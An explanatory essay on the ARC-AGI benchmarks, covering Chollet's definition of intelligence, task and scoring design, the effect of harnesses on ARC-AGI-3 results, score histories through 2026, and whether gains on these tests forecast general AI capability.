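# Whether Progress on Abstract Reasoning Benchmarks Forecasts General AI Capability

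## What abstract reasoning tests measure and what is claimed for them

Abstract reasoning tests set problems that need little learned knowledge. The solver must work out each problem's rule on the spot, from a few examples or by trial and error. Psychologists have long given such tests to people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern. The best-known test in artificial intelligence is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games that come without instructions. AI systems began near zero on each version and rose close to the maximum, within about six months on the latest. People disagree over whether such gains forecast general capability, meaning the ability to do well across a wide range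 of cognitive tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what the tests measure.

### Skill and intelligence

The series began as a criticism of how researchers measured progress. Programs had beaten champions at chess and Go, and François Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that each victory showed skill at one task and very little else. A chess program's strength may come from rules that programmers wrote into it or from millions of practice games, but either way it can only play chess. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop and which now maintains the tests, still argues that developers can use unlimited prior knowledge or training data to "buy" skill and so hide how poorly a system generalises.

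Chollet proposed to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He wrote the definition out in algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Simplified, the formula is:

> intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

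Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on a task. Priors are what the system had before it started, and experience is what it takes in while practising, both counted only so far as they help with that task. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the shortest program that solves the test situations is missing from the shortest program that solves the practice situations. If a solution that fits the practice situations already handles the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence however well it performs. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task but one needed twice the combined priors and experience, its intelligence on that task is half as high under the formula. The formula averages over a chosen scope of tasks, so the result is relative to that scope.

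Nobody computes this number for a real system, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program and nobody can measure how much of a given solution a large language model already learned in training. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers to state which priors the tasks assume, keep the practice material small, and make the test tasks differ from anything the solver has seen.

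*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skill is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this definition captures the whole intuitive notion. Someone who shares that doubt can accept that ARC-AGI measures something real and still deny that it measures intelligence as such.

### A grid puzzle, worked through

Every test requires some prior knowledge, and Chollet wanted his to require only what people have from early childhood. He drew on the "core knowledge" research of developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke. He allowed the tasks to require knowing that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes can have symmetry, an inside and an outside. He excluded language and facts about the world.

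The sample task below is smaller than most real tasks but works the same way. Each letter is a coloured cell and each dot is an empty one. Each of the two examples shows an input grid on the left and the correct output on the right. The solver must draw the output for the test grid.

```
EXAMPLE 1                  EXAMPLE 2                  TEST
R . . . .    . . . . .     B B B B .    B B B B .     . P P P .
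. G G G .    . G G G .     B . . B .    B Y Y B .     . P . P .
. G . G .    . G R G .     B . . B .    B Y Y B .     . P . P .
. G G G .    . G G G .     B B B B .    B B B B .     . P P P .
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . . . Y    . . . . .     O . . . .
```

Example 1 alone allows several rules. Perhaps the red cell slides two squares down the diagonal, or perhaps the inside of a frame always turns red. Example 2 removes both, since one yellow cell has become four and no red appears anywhere. What fits both examples is that the frame stays as it is, the stray cell disappears, and its colour fills the space that the frame encloses. Applied to the test grid, the rule leaves the purple frame alone, empties the bottom-left corner and puts orange in the two enclosed cells:

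```
. P P P .
. P O P .
. P O P .
. P P P .
. . . . .
```

The solver needed to understand objects, enclosure and the idea that colour can transfer from one thing to another. The examples contained no purple or orange, so matching by colour would have failed.

### What each version added

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 such tasks, each typically with about three examples. The grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. A solver must get the whole output grid right, including its dimensions, and Chollet originally allowed three attempts. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for the statistical learning that most AI systems relied on in 2019. Chollet used only three testers to check that people could solve the tasks.

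ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complex. Its tasks require solvers to reason in several steps, apply rules one after another, and read a shape as a symbol for something else in the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for a task from the 2019 set and about 300 seconds for one from the 2025 set. The foundation tested the newer tasks on more than 400 untrained people and reported that people could solve all of them.

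*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, explains that this figure means at least two people solved at least part of each task within two attempts, out of an average of nine or ten who saw it. The figure is not any one person's score, and the post's author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks in the set on which ARC Prize ranks AI systems. A model at 90% could therefore score below the advertised human mark but above most of the people who took the test.

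In ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced static puzzles with turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous competition, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The player is not told what the game is about or what counts as winning.

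The foundation set out to test four abilities. The first is exploring, such as pressing a key to see what happens. The second, which it calls modelling, is turning those observations into a working idea of the game, such as that the small square pushes blocks and that red cells are fatal. Goal-setting is guessing what the player is supposed to achieve, and planning is finding a route there and correcting it when a move has an unexpected effect. The grid puzzles tested mostly modelling, since they supplied the examples and the goal was always the same.

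Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player acting at random may complete, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. To keep the games varied, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They assumed much the same core knowledge as before, plus some intuitive physics, and banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

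### Public tasks, hidden tasks and human players

Developers can train a model on public tasks, either deliberately or because copies appear in the data they collect, so ARC Prize ranks systems on hidden tasks. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which carries some risk of leakage because the tasks must pass through the developers' servers. It uses a fully private set for the prize competition and shares that set with very few partners.

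For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation published roughly ten training tasks for every private task. ARC-AGI-3 instead has only 25 public games, compared with 55 semi-private and 55 private ones. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. Outside researchers can usually work only with the public games. *Schema* (2026), for example, reports results on all 25, which have 183 levels in total. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores may mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

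Human testing for the games was far more extensive than for the puzzles. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game solved, and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game once, with no instructions. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level.

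ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which launched the games, states that "Humans score 100%". This claim rests on the entry rule for games and means that, for each game, somebody off the street can solve it. That is a good reason to think the games are fair, but an ordinary person who tried them all would fail a large share. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%, and the public games are the easier ones. All ten players finished one of these games, and two of fourteen finished another.

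### From action counts to a score

The score on the grid puzzles is the share of tasks solved. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also depend on action efficiency, meaning how many moves the solver needs to complete a level compared with people. The news site The Decoder pointed out at the launch that these scores are therefore not comparable with scores on the earlier versions.

Under the current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, each completed level earns:

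> level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the final score is the unweighted average over games. Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of ten actions each, and a model takes 10, 20, 8 and 40 actions on the first four and never finishes the last. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1.15 (capped from a squared ratio of 1.56), 0.0625 and 0. The weighted sum is 5.2 out of a possible 15, so the model scores about 35% on the game. Perfect play on the first four levels could not have raised this above 67%, because another rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed.

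Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of about ten players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. In mid-April, ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%. The 20 April revision of the technical paper calls the baseline for official scores the "upper median". This is the middle player by number of actions or, if the number of players is even, whichever of the middle two took more actions. With four finishers, it is the one in third place. The March launch scores therefore use the stricter second-best baseline, while the September 2026 scores use the median.

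The foundation made the change for two reasons. On at least one level, a player could reach the minimum number of moves only by making a lucky early choice. Also, a tester who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of the change at about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be large because the rule squares the ratio of the baseline's moves to the model's. If the second-best player took 20 moves and the median player took 40, a model that takes 40 scores 25% under the old standard and 100% under the new one.

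Both baselines count only people who completed a level, whereas a model that gives up gets a zero. Momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called this "basically p-hacking" soon after the launch. That is too strong, because the foundation published the rule in full, but the selection does mean that 100% represents the typical successful player and is higher than the average participant would score.

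Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes or use its tools without lowering its score. *ARC Prize 2025* nevertheless treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. Of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula, the action count captures the experience a system gathers during the test but omits its priors, which for a language model include everything it absorbed in training. A model that needs fewer moves than people has therefore matched them on only one of the two terms.

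### The harness

A language model takes in text or images and outputs text. To play a game, it needs software, called a harness, that gives it the board, passes on its move, and determines how much of the game's history to include in the next turn's input. The harness may also supply tools, such as a place to run code. Memory is the pressing problem in ARC-AGI-3 because each frame has 4,096 cells, and a few hundred frames can fill a model's context window.

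Harnesses can change results enormously. The foundation commissioned researchers to build harnesses for a few public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one from a team at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the Duke harness. The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that the models could perceive the boards well enough and that much of the gain came from human ingenuity about particular games. It kept custom harnesses off the official leaderboard and tested models with a minimal one that had a prompt of a few sentences, no tools, and only the model's last reply carried from turn to turn.

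ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two official conditions under which the foundation was reporting scores by September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own memory features, which keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. The best scores for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, differed by 37 points between the two harnesses. The Standard result allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what a customer would get. Neither harness involves preparation for particular games, so the higher score is legitimate, but an ARC-AGI-3 score is incomplete if quoted without its harness.

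### Proof, accompaniment and advance signal

Commentators differ widely in how much they conclude from a new model's sharp improvement on one of these tests. When Chollet introduced his test, he listed among its weaknesses that nobody had established its validity, meaning how well scores predict performance on anything outside the test. He called for large studies on people and, once AI systems could solve the tasks, studies of how well their scores predicted performance on useful work.

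The boldest conclusion is that a high score proves general intelligence. This would require strong construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend. Researchers would have to rule out other ways to get a high score, such as training on material made to resemble the test, and show that the same system learns as efficiently as people on very different unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It has said that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it notes that the test's games are closed, deterministic and narrow in format. It does expect any future AGI to pass, which makes passing a necessary condition in its view. A failure would then show that a system lacks something AGI requires, while a success would remove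 one reason to doubt that the system is AGI.

A weaker claim is that models that do better on ARC-AGI also tend to do better elsewhere. Comparing the scores of many models on many tests can settle this, but the comparison has to adjust for release date. Scores on almost every benchmark have risen with time, so scores on any two will correlate across models released years apart, even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common. The adjustment removes the part of each score that the model's release date predicts. If the scores still correlate afterward, a model's ARC-AGI score is informative about what it can do now.

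Forecasting also requires that the gain on the test come before the wider gain. The ARC Prize foundation claims this for its tests. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that the earlier versions had "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents, and the technical paper has a section headed "Predictive power". Much of what that section describes is tracking, in which a test registers a breakthrough as it arrives. An example is its claim that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time to pinpoint the arrival of fluid reasoning in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Showing prediction would require the dates when the test score jumped and when performance on other work rose, along with a record of what anyone said in between about what would follow. It would also require the misses, both the jumps after which little happened and the wider gains that no jump preceded.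 Finally, forecasts that use the test would have to be more accurate than those made by extending the trend in the wider measures themselves.

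## How the scores rose from 2019 to 2026

AI systems went from zero to near the maximum score in about six years on ARC-AGI-1, about a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The table gives the main steps. Most of its figures from June 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of 38 model entries, and most of the earlier ones come from ARC Prize's announcements. The three scores marked "self-reported" are the developers' own measurements, as listed on *ARC-AGI-2*, a There's AI For That page that collects benchmark results.

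| Version | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| | Dec 2024 | o3 (test version) | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit |
| | Dec 2024 | o3 (test version) | 87.5% | 172 times the computing |
| | Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | best commercial models | about 3% | |
| | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
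| | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | self-reported |
| | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | self-reported |
| | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | self-reported |
| | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | $5,200 for the run |
| | 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | official minimal harness |
| | 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | official minimal harness |
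| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| | 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | harness not stated |

### The grid puzzles

For four years, language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores then jumped in December 2024 with o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI had trained the tested version on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and it later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. The tested version received two scores, and the higher one took 172 times as much computing for only about 12 more points.

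Costs then fell quickly. In 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 88.0% for 67 cents a task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, slightly more than o3 had scored with its extra computing. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now share the top score of 98.5%. The two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish the best systems from each other or from people.

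The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose fastest between late 2025 and April 2026, from 37.6% to 85.0%. The rise had little to do with price. Opus 4.8 solved 72.1% of the tasks at $2.74 each, nearly double the score of Opus 4.5 for about 50 cents more per task. Testing conditions for the puzzles have been fairly uniform, because ARC Prize gives every solver two attempts at each test grid and tests commercial models without tools.

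### Open competition entries

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants have a small computing budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and drew 1,455 teams. NVARC won with 24%, while the runner-up scored 16.5% and the fifth-placed team 6.5%. NVARC trained its network on large numbers of artificial puzzles and then, during the test, trained it a little further on the examples of each new task before answering.

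ARC Prize (2025) published the winning score alongside those of commercial systems:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | 54% | about $31 |

Opus 4.5, the best unassisted commercial model, scored about one and a half times as high as NVARC but cost eleven times as much per task. NVARC came from a small team with a tiny budget, yet it scored within 14 points of Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because contest entries are tested on the fully private tasks and commercial models on the semi-private ones. Poetiq's software made Gemini 3 Pro produce candidate solutions, check them and revise them, which raised its score by 23 points and its cost almost fortyfold.

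Some entries to the contest's paper prize were even smaller. The Tiny Recursive Model, which drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times, has seven million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle untrained, learning only from that puzzle for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. Both networks scored well above GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1, though neither can hold a conversation or write code.

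The 2026 contest added ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June, with a program called The Duck. ARC Prize (2026) describes The Duck as a small open-source language model that treats each game as a coding problem. It receives the board as Python variables, runs code to analyse them, makes a move, checks the result and repeats the process. In its verified tests of commercial models, ARC Prize provides no such tools by default.

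### The games from March to July 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, four leading models scored between 0.0% and 0.3%, in runs that cost $2,200 to $8,900, according to a copy of ARC Prize's announcement on the forum Elektrine. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then set a record of about 1.5%, at a cost of around $10,000.

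The record passed 7% and then 30% within fifteen days in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting, so its score of 30.16% may not have been the best it could do.

OpenAI thought its model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% score on ARC-AGI-3 looked wrong, because the model was struggling with small puzzle games even though, by the company's account, it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out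 the game afresh each turn. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

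OpenAI had an interest in the result, but its explanation is plausible and ARC Prize's later tests support it. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute then centered on whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older programming interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the interface caused some of the gap between Sol's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16%.

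Sol's 38.3% on the public games is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.16% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. In its posts on Opus 4.8, it said it had designed the public games to be easier, but in its testing policy, as of November 2026, it calls them harder. The scores fit the earlier account, since Opus 4.8 got 4.9% on the public games and about 1.4% on the hidden ones, and Sol got 13.3% and 7.8% under the official harness.

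### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it under both conditions. Suppose that Astra has worked out, after a long stretch of reasoning, that a purple block moves only when a switch is on. Under the Standard harness, that discovery survives to the next move only if Astra writes it into its visible notes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning behind it stays available too. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

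| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

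Astra's scores varied by 45 points across reasoning effort levels under the Standard harness, but by only three under the Provider Adapter harness, which kept its memory intact. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory intact than in its best Standard result. The memory also made runs cheaper and faster. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and took less than a third of the time.

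ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max are no reason to think it plays better at high effort. The Standard result at low effort is half the result at none. That difference is harder to dismiss, and ARC Prize does not explain it.

All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much per game.

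Astra's 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is the more informative figure for judging whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. The people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one key press to the next, and the Provider Adapter comes closer to that than the Standard conditions do. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

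The two harnesses matter more for measuring the speed of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came without retained reasoning. It is fairer to compare the two models under the same condition. Without retained reasoning, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With it, the score rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, although the 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure and comes from the public games. Either way, OpenAI's best model gained more than 50 points in about two months, so the new harness did not create the jump, though it made the headline figure much larger.

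### Whether one version predicted the next

By November, five more entries had scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3. The last, GPT-6.2, scored 100.00%, which under the scoring rule means it finished every level of every game. This is not evidence that GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6, which ARC Prize lists at 99.95%.

These later scores are hard to compare because the list gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per entry without naming the harness used. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allow either the Standard or the Provider Adapter harness, though under the testing policy each result is supposed to be clearly labeled. GPT-6's 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter result and is far from its Standard result. The other scores above 96% probably come from the same kind of test, but ARC Prize's list does not confirm this.

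Thirteen entries on the list have at least 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and a score on ARC-AGI-3:

| Entry | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 Nov | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% | not stated |
| GPT-6 | 2 Sep | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 Nov | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% | not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% | not stated |
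| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% | not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 Sep | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.37% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 Sep | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% | not stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% | official minimal |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% | official minimal |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 Oct | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% | not stated |
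| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 Sep | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% | not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 Nov | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% | not stated |

These models' ARC-AGI-1 scores lie within four points of each other, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores run from 2.55% to 100%. Solving nearly all the original puzzles therefore did not predict whether a model would master the ARC-AGI-3 games or fail almost completely. ARC-AGI-2 scores were a better predictor at the extremes. Every model above 93% on ARC-AGI-2 scored at least 96% on the games, and every model below 83% scored under 6%. Between 83% and 93%, ARC-AGI-2 scores were little help in predicting game results, since GPT-5.6 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles but far worse on the games.

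Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2, but they differ by 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness could explain that gap, since at low effort, changing the harness alone raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Until ARC Prize says how it tested each model, we can't tell whether Sonnet has an ability that Inkling lacks.

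Sol and Astra are a cleaner comparison because both have results without retained reasoning. The GPT-6 entry leads the GPT-5.6 entry by one point on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, yet Astra leads Sol by 55 points on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Scores on the puzzles were already too close to the maximum to show the difference. ARC-AGI-3 scoring also widens the gap by squaring the ratio of moves, so a 55-point lead need not mean a proportionate lead in ability.

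The entries are also inconsistent and incomplete. Opus 5's puzzle scores come from its max setting, while its game score comes from its high setting. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 entries each cover a family of three models. Only half of the 38 entries have an ARC-AGI-3 score.

The models' ranking carried over from the puzzles to the games much better than their scores did. Across the 19 entries with results on all three versions, the ranking on either set of puzzles correlates at about 0.9 with the ranking on the games, where 1 is a perfect match. Release dates cannot fully explain this, because the models released in October and November included some at both ends of the scale. The harness might explain some of it, if ARC Prize used the Provider Adapter mainly for companies whose models already led on the puzzles.

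## The view that gains on these tests signal wider progress

Models rank similarly on the puzzles and the games, so the three versions of ARC-AGI give broadly consistent results. People at the ARC Prize Foundation think that a model that improves sharply on these tests has probably become better at learning unfamiliar things, and that this ability matters far beyond puzzles. They base this view on how they choose the tasks.

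### Why a gain might mean something wider

People are the only general intelligence anyone has seen. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, started from this point in a 2025 talk that the conference series AI Engineer has summarised. He drew from it a method for finding what AI systems lack, which is to look for problems that people can solve and AI can't. The resulting argument runs roughly as follows:

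1. Each task is new to the solver, so the solver can't answer from memory.
2. The tasks need only knowledge that people have from early childhood. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain a failure, and extra knowledge shouldn't produce a success.
3. Ordinary people can solve the tasks, while AI systems that pass expert exams fail them.
4. The difference between people and those systems must lie in how well they learn something new.
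5. When an AI system later solves fresh tasks of the same kind, that difference has shrunk or gone.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) contrasted this approach with tests of what it called "PhD++" skills. A model may do better on a graduate chemistry exam because its training data contained more chemistry, but it can't improve that way on a task that requires no subject knowledge. Kamradt made the same point in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, saying he already knew that OpenAI's o3 could do many things better than he could, but that it lacked a person's power to generalise.

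So far the argument concerns only one difference between people and machines. It supports a claim about wider progress only if people use the same ability nearly everywhere else. Kamradt believes they do because everyday life rarely consists of isolated questions. People act, see what happens and adjust, and the games require the same.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues on economic grounds that today's reasoning models can automate work only in fields where the underlying model already has enough knowledge and software can check answers exactly, as in programming. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive, so automation spreads field by field, starting where it pays best. A model that could learn an unfamiliar field by exploring it would need much less of this preparation, and progress could come in many fields at once. If the benchmark's games test that kind of learning, a jump in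 scores could signal such progress. But the games also give exact feedback, because a level ends when the player wins it, so success on them doesn't show that a model can learn where nobody can say precisely what counts as a right answer.

### The residual gap

The foundation defines the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI as the tasks that are still easy for people and hard for AI. By this definition, AGI arrives when nobody can find any more such tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap as "definitionally a moving target". As models improve, old tasks drop out of the set and the foundation looks for new ones that current models fail, so scores on each new version start near zero.

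Failure on these tests is therefore stronger evidence than success. A system that can acquire any skill a person can should be able to learn a simple game, so consistent failure at simple games is strong evidence that it is not such a system. If developers adjust the system until it succeeds, that evidence is gone, but the result doesn't show whether the system can learn other skills.

The foundation's staff made this argument before any model could play the games well. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for ARC-AGI-3, said that saturating the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't while the test remained unsolved. Kamradt said evidence could overturn the foundation's claim that AGI had not arrived, since the claim rested on people being able to solve these problems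 when AI could not. When ARC Prize released its records of human play, it presented them as proof that AGI did not yet exist.

Failure is weaker evidence than these statements suggest, because people fail too. Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, although groups of five to ten people found all the answers between them. A machine that failed a third of the tasks would therefore match the average person, even though some people could solve the tasks it failed. No individual can do everything that somebody can do, so failure is strong evidence only when a machine does far worse than a typical person, as the leading models did in spring 2026.

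The failure also has to come from the model rather than from how it was tested. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol trailed the estimated score of the average tester by about 35 points on the public games, but OpenAI recovered about 25 of those points by changing two settings. The official test therefore greatly overstated how much worse Sol played than people.

However, closing one gap between human and AI performance can't show how near AGI is, since nobody knows how many other gaps remain. Even if testers could no longer find any gaps, that could mean either that the machines had become general or that the testers had run out of ideas for hard tasks.

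### Fewer moves than people

The best evidence for this view so far is how few moves GPT-6 Astra needed. Counting moves guards against success by trial and error, which was a concern in ARC Prize's 2025 preview contest. The winning program learned to predict which actions would change the screen and completed 18 levels. The foundation describes the top two entries as trying as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

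ARC Prize says that before the launch it expected later systems to have a milder form of the same weakness, with action efficiency still separating people from AI. It assumed that even an AI that solved a game might need many more moves than a person to find out how the game worked. But with its memory intact and its reasoning effort at max, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

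ARC Prize also noticed that leading models usually either misunderstand a game or, once they grasp its rules, play it about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that the difficulty lay in working out the rules, which is what the designers set out to test.

The comparison may favor Astra. The foundation paid its testers a bonus for each game they solved but nothing extra for solving it in few moves. They had 90 minutes for several games, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened instead of thinking for five minutes. Astra could think between moves without a time limit. That difference may account for some of the 51.7%, but it can't account for the whole result, because a player who hasn't understood a game gains little by thinking longer, and Astra finished nearly every level.

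Counting moves also measures only one kind of efficiency. The designers used this single number to stand for data, time, computing and risk as well, a choice that *ARC-AGI-3* calls "opinionated". People probably still use far less energy than AI systems. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents per game as electricity, while Astra's run at max effort cost about $315 per game, though that price covers much more than electricity.

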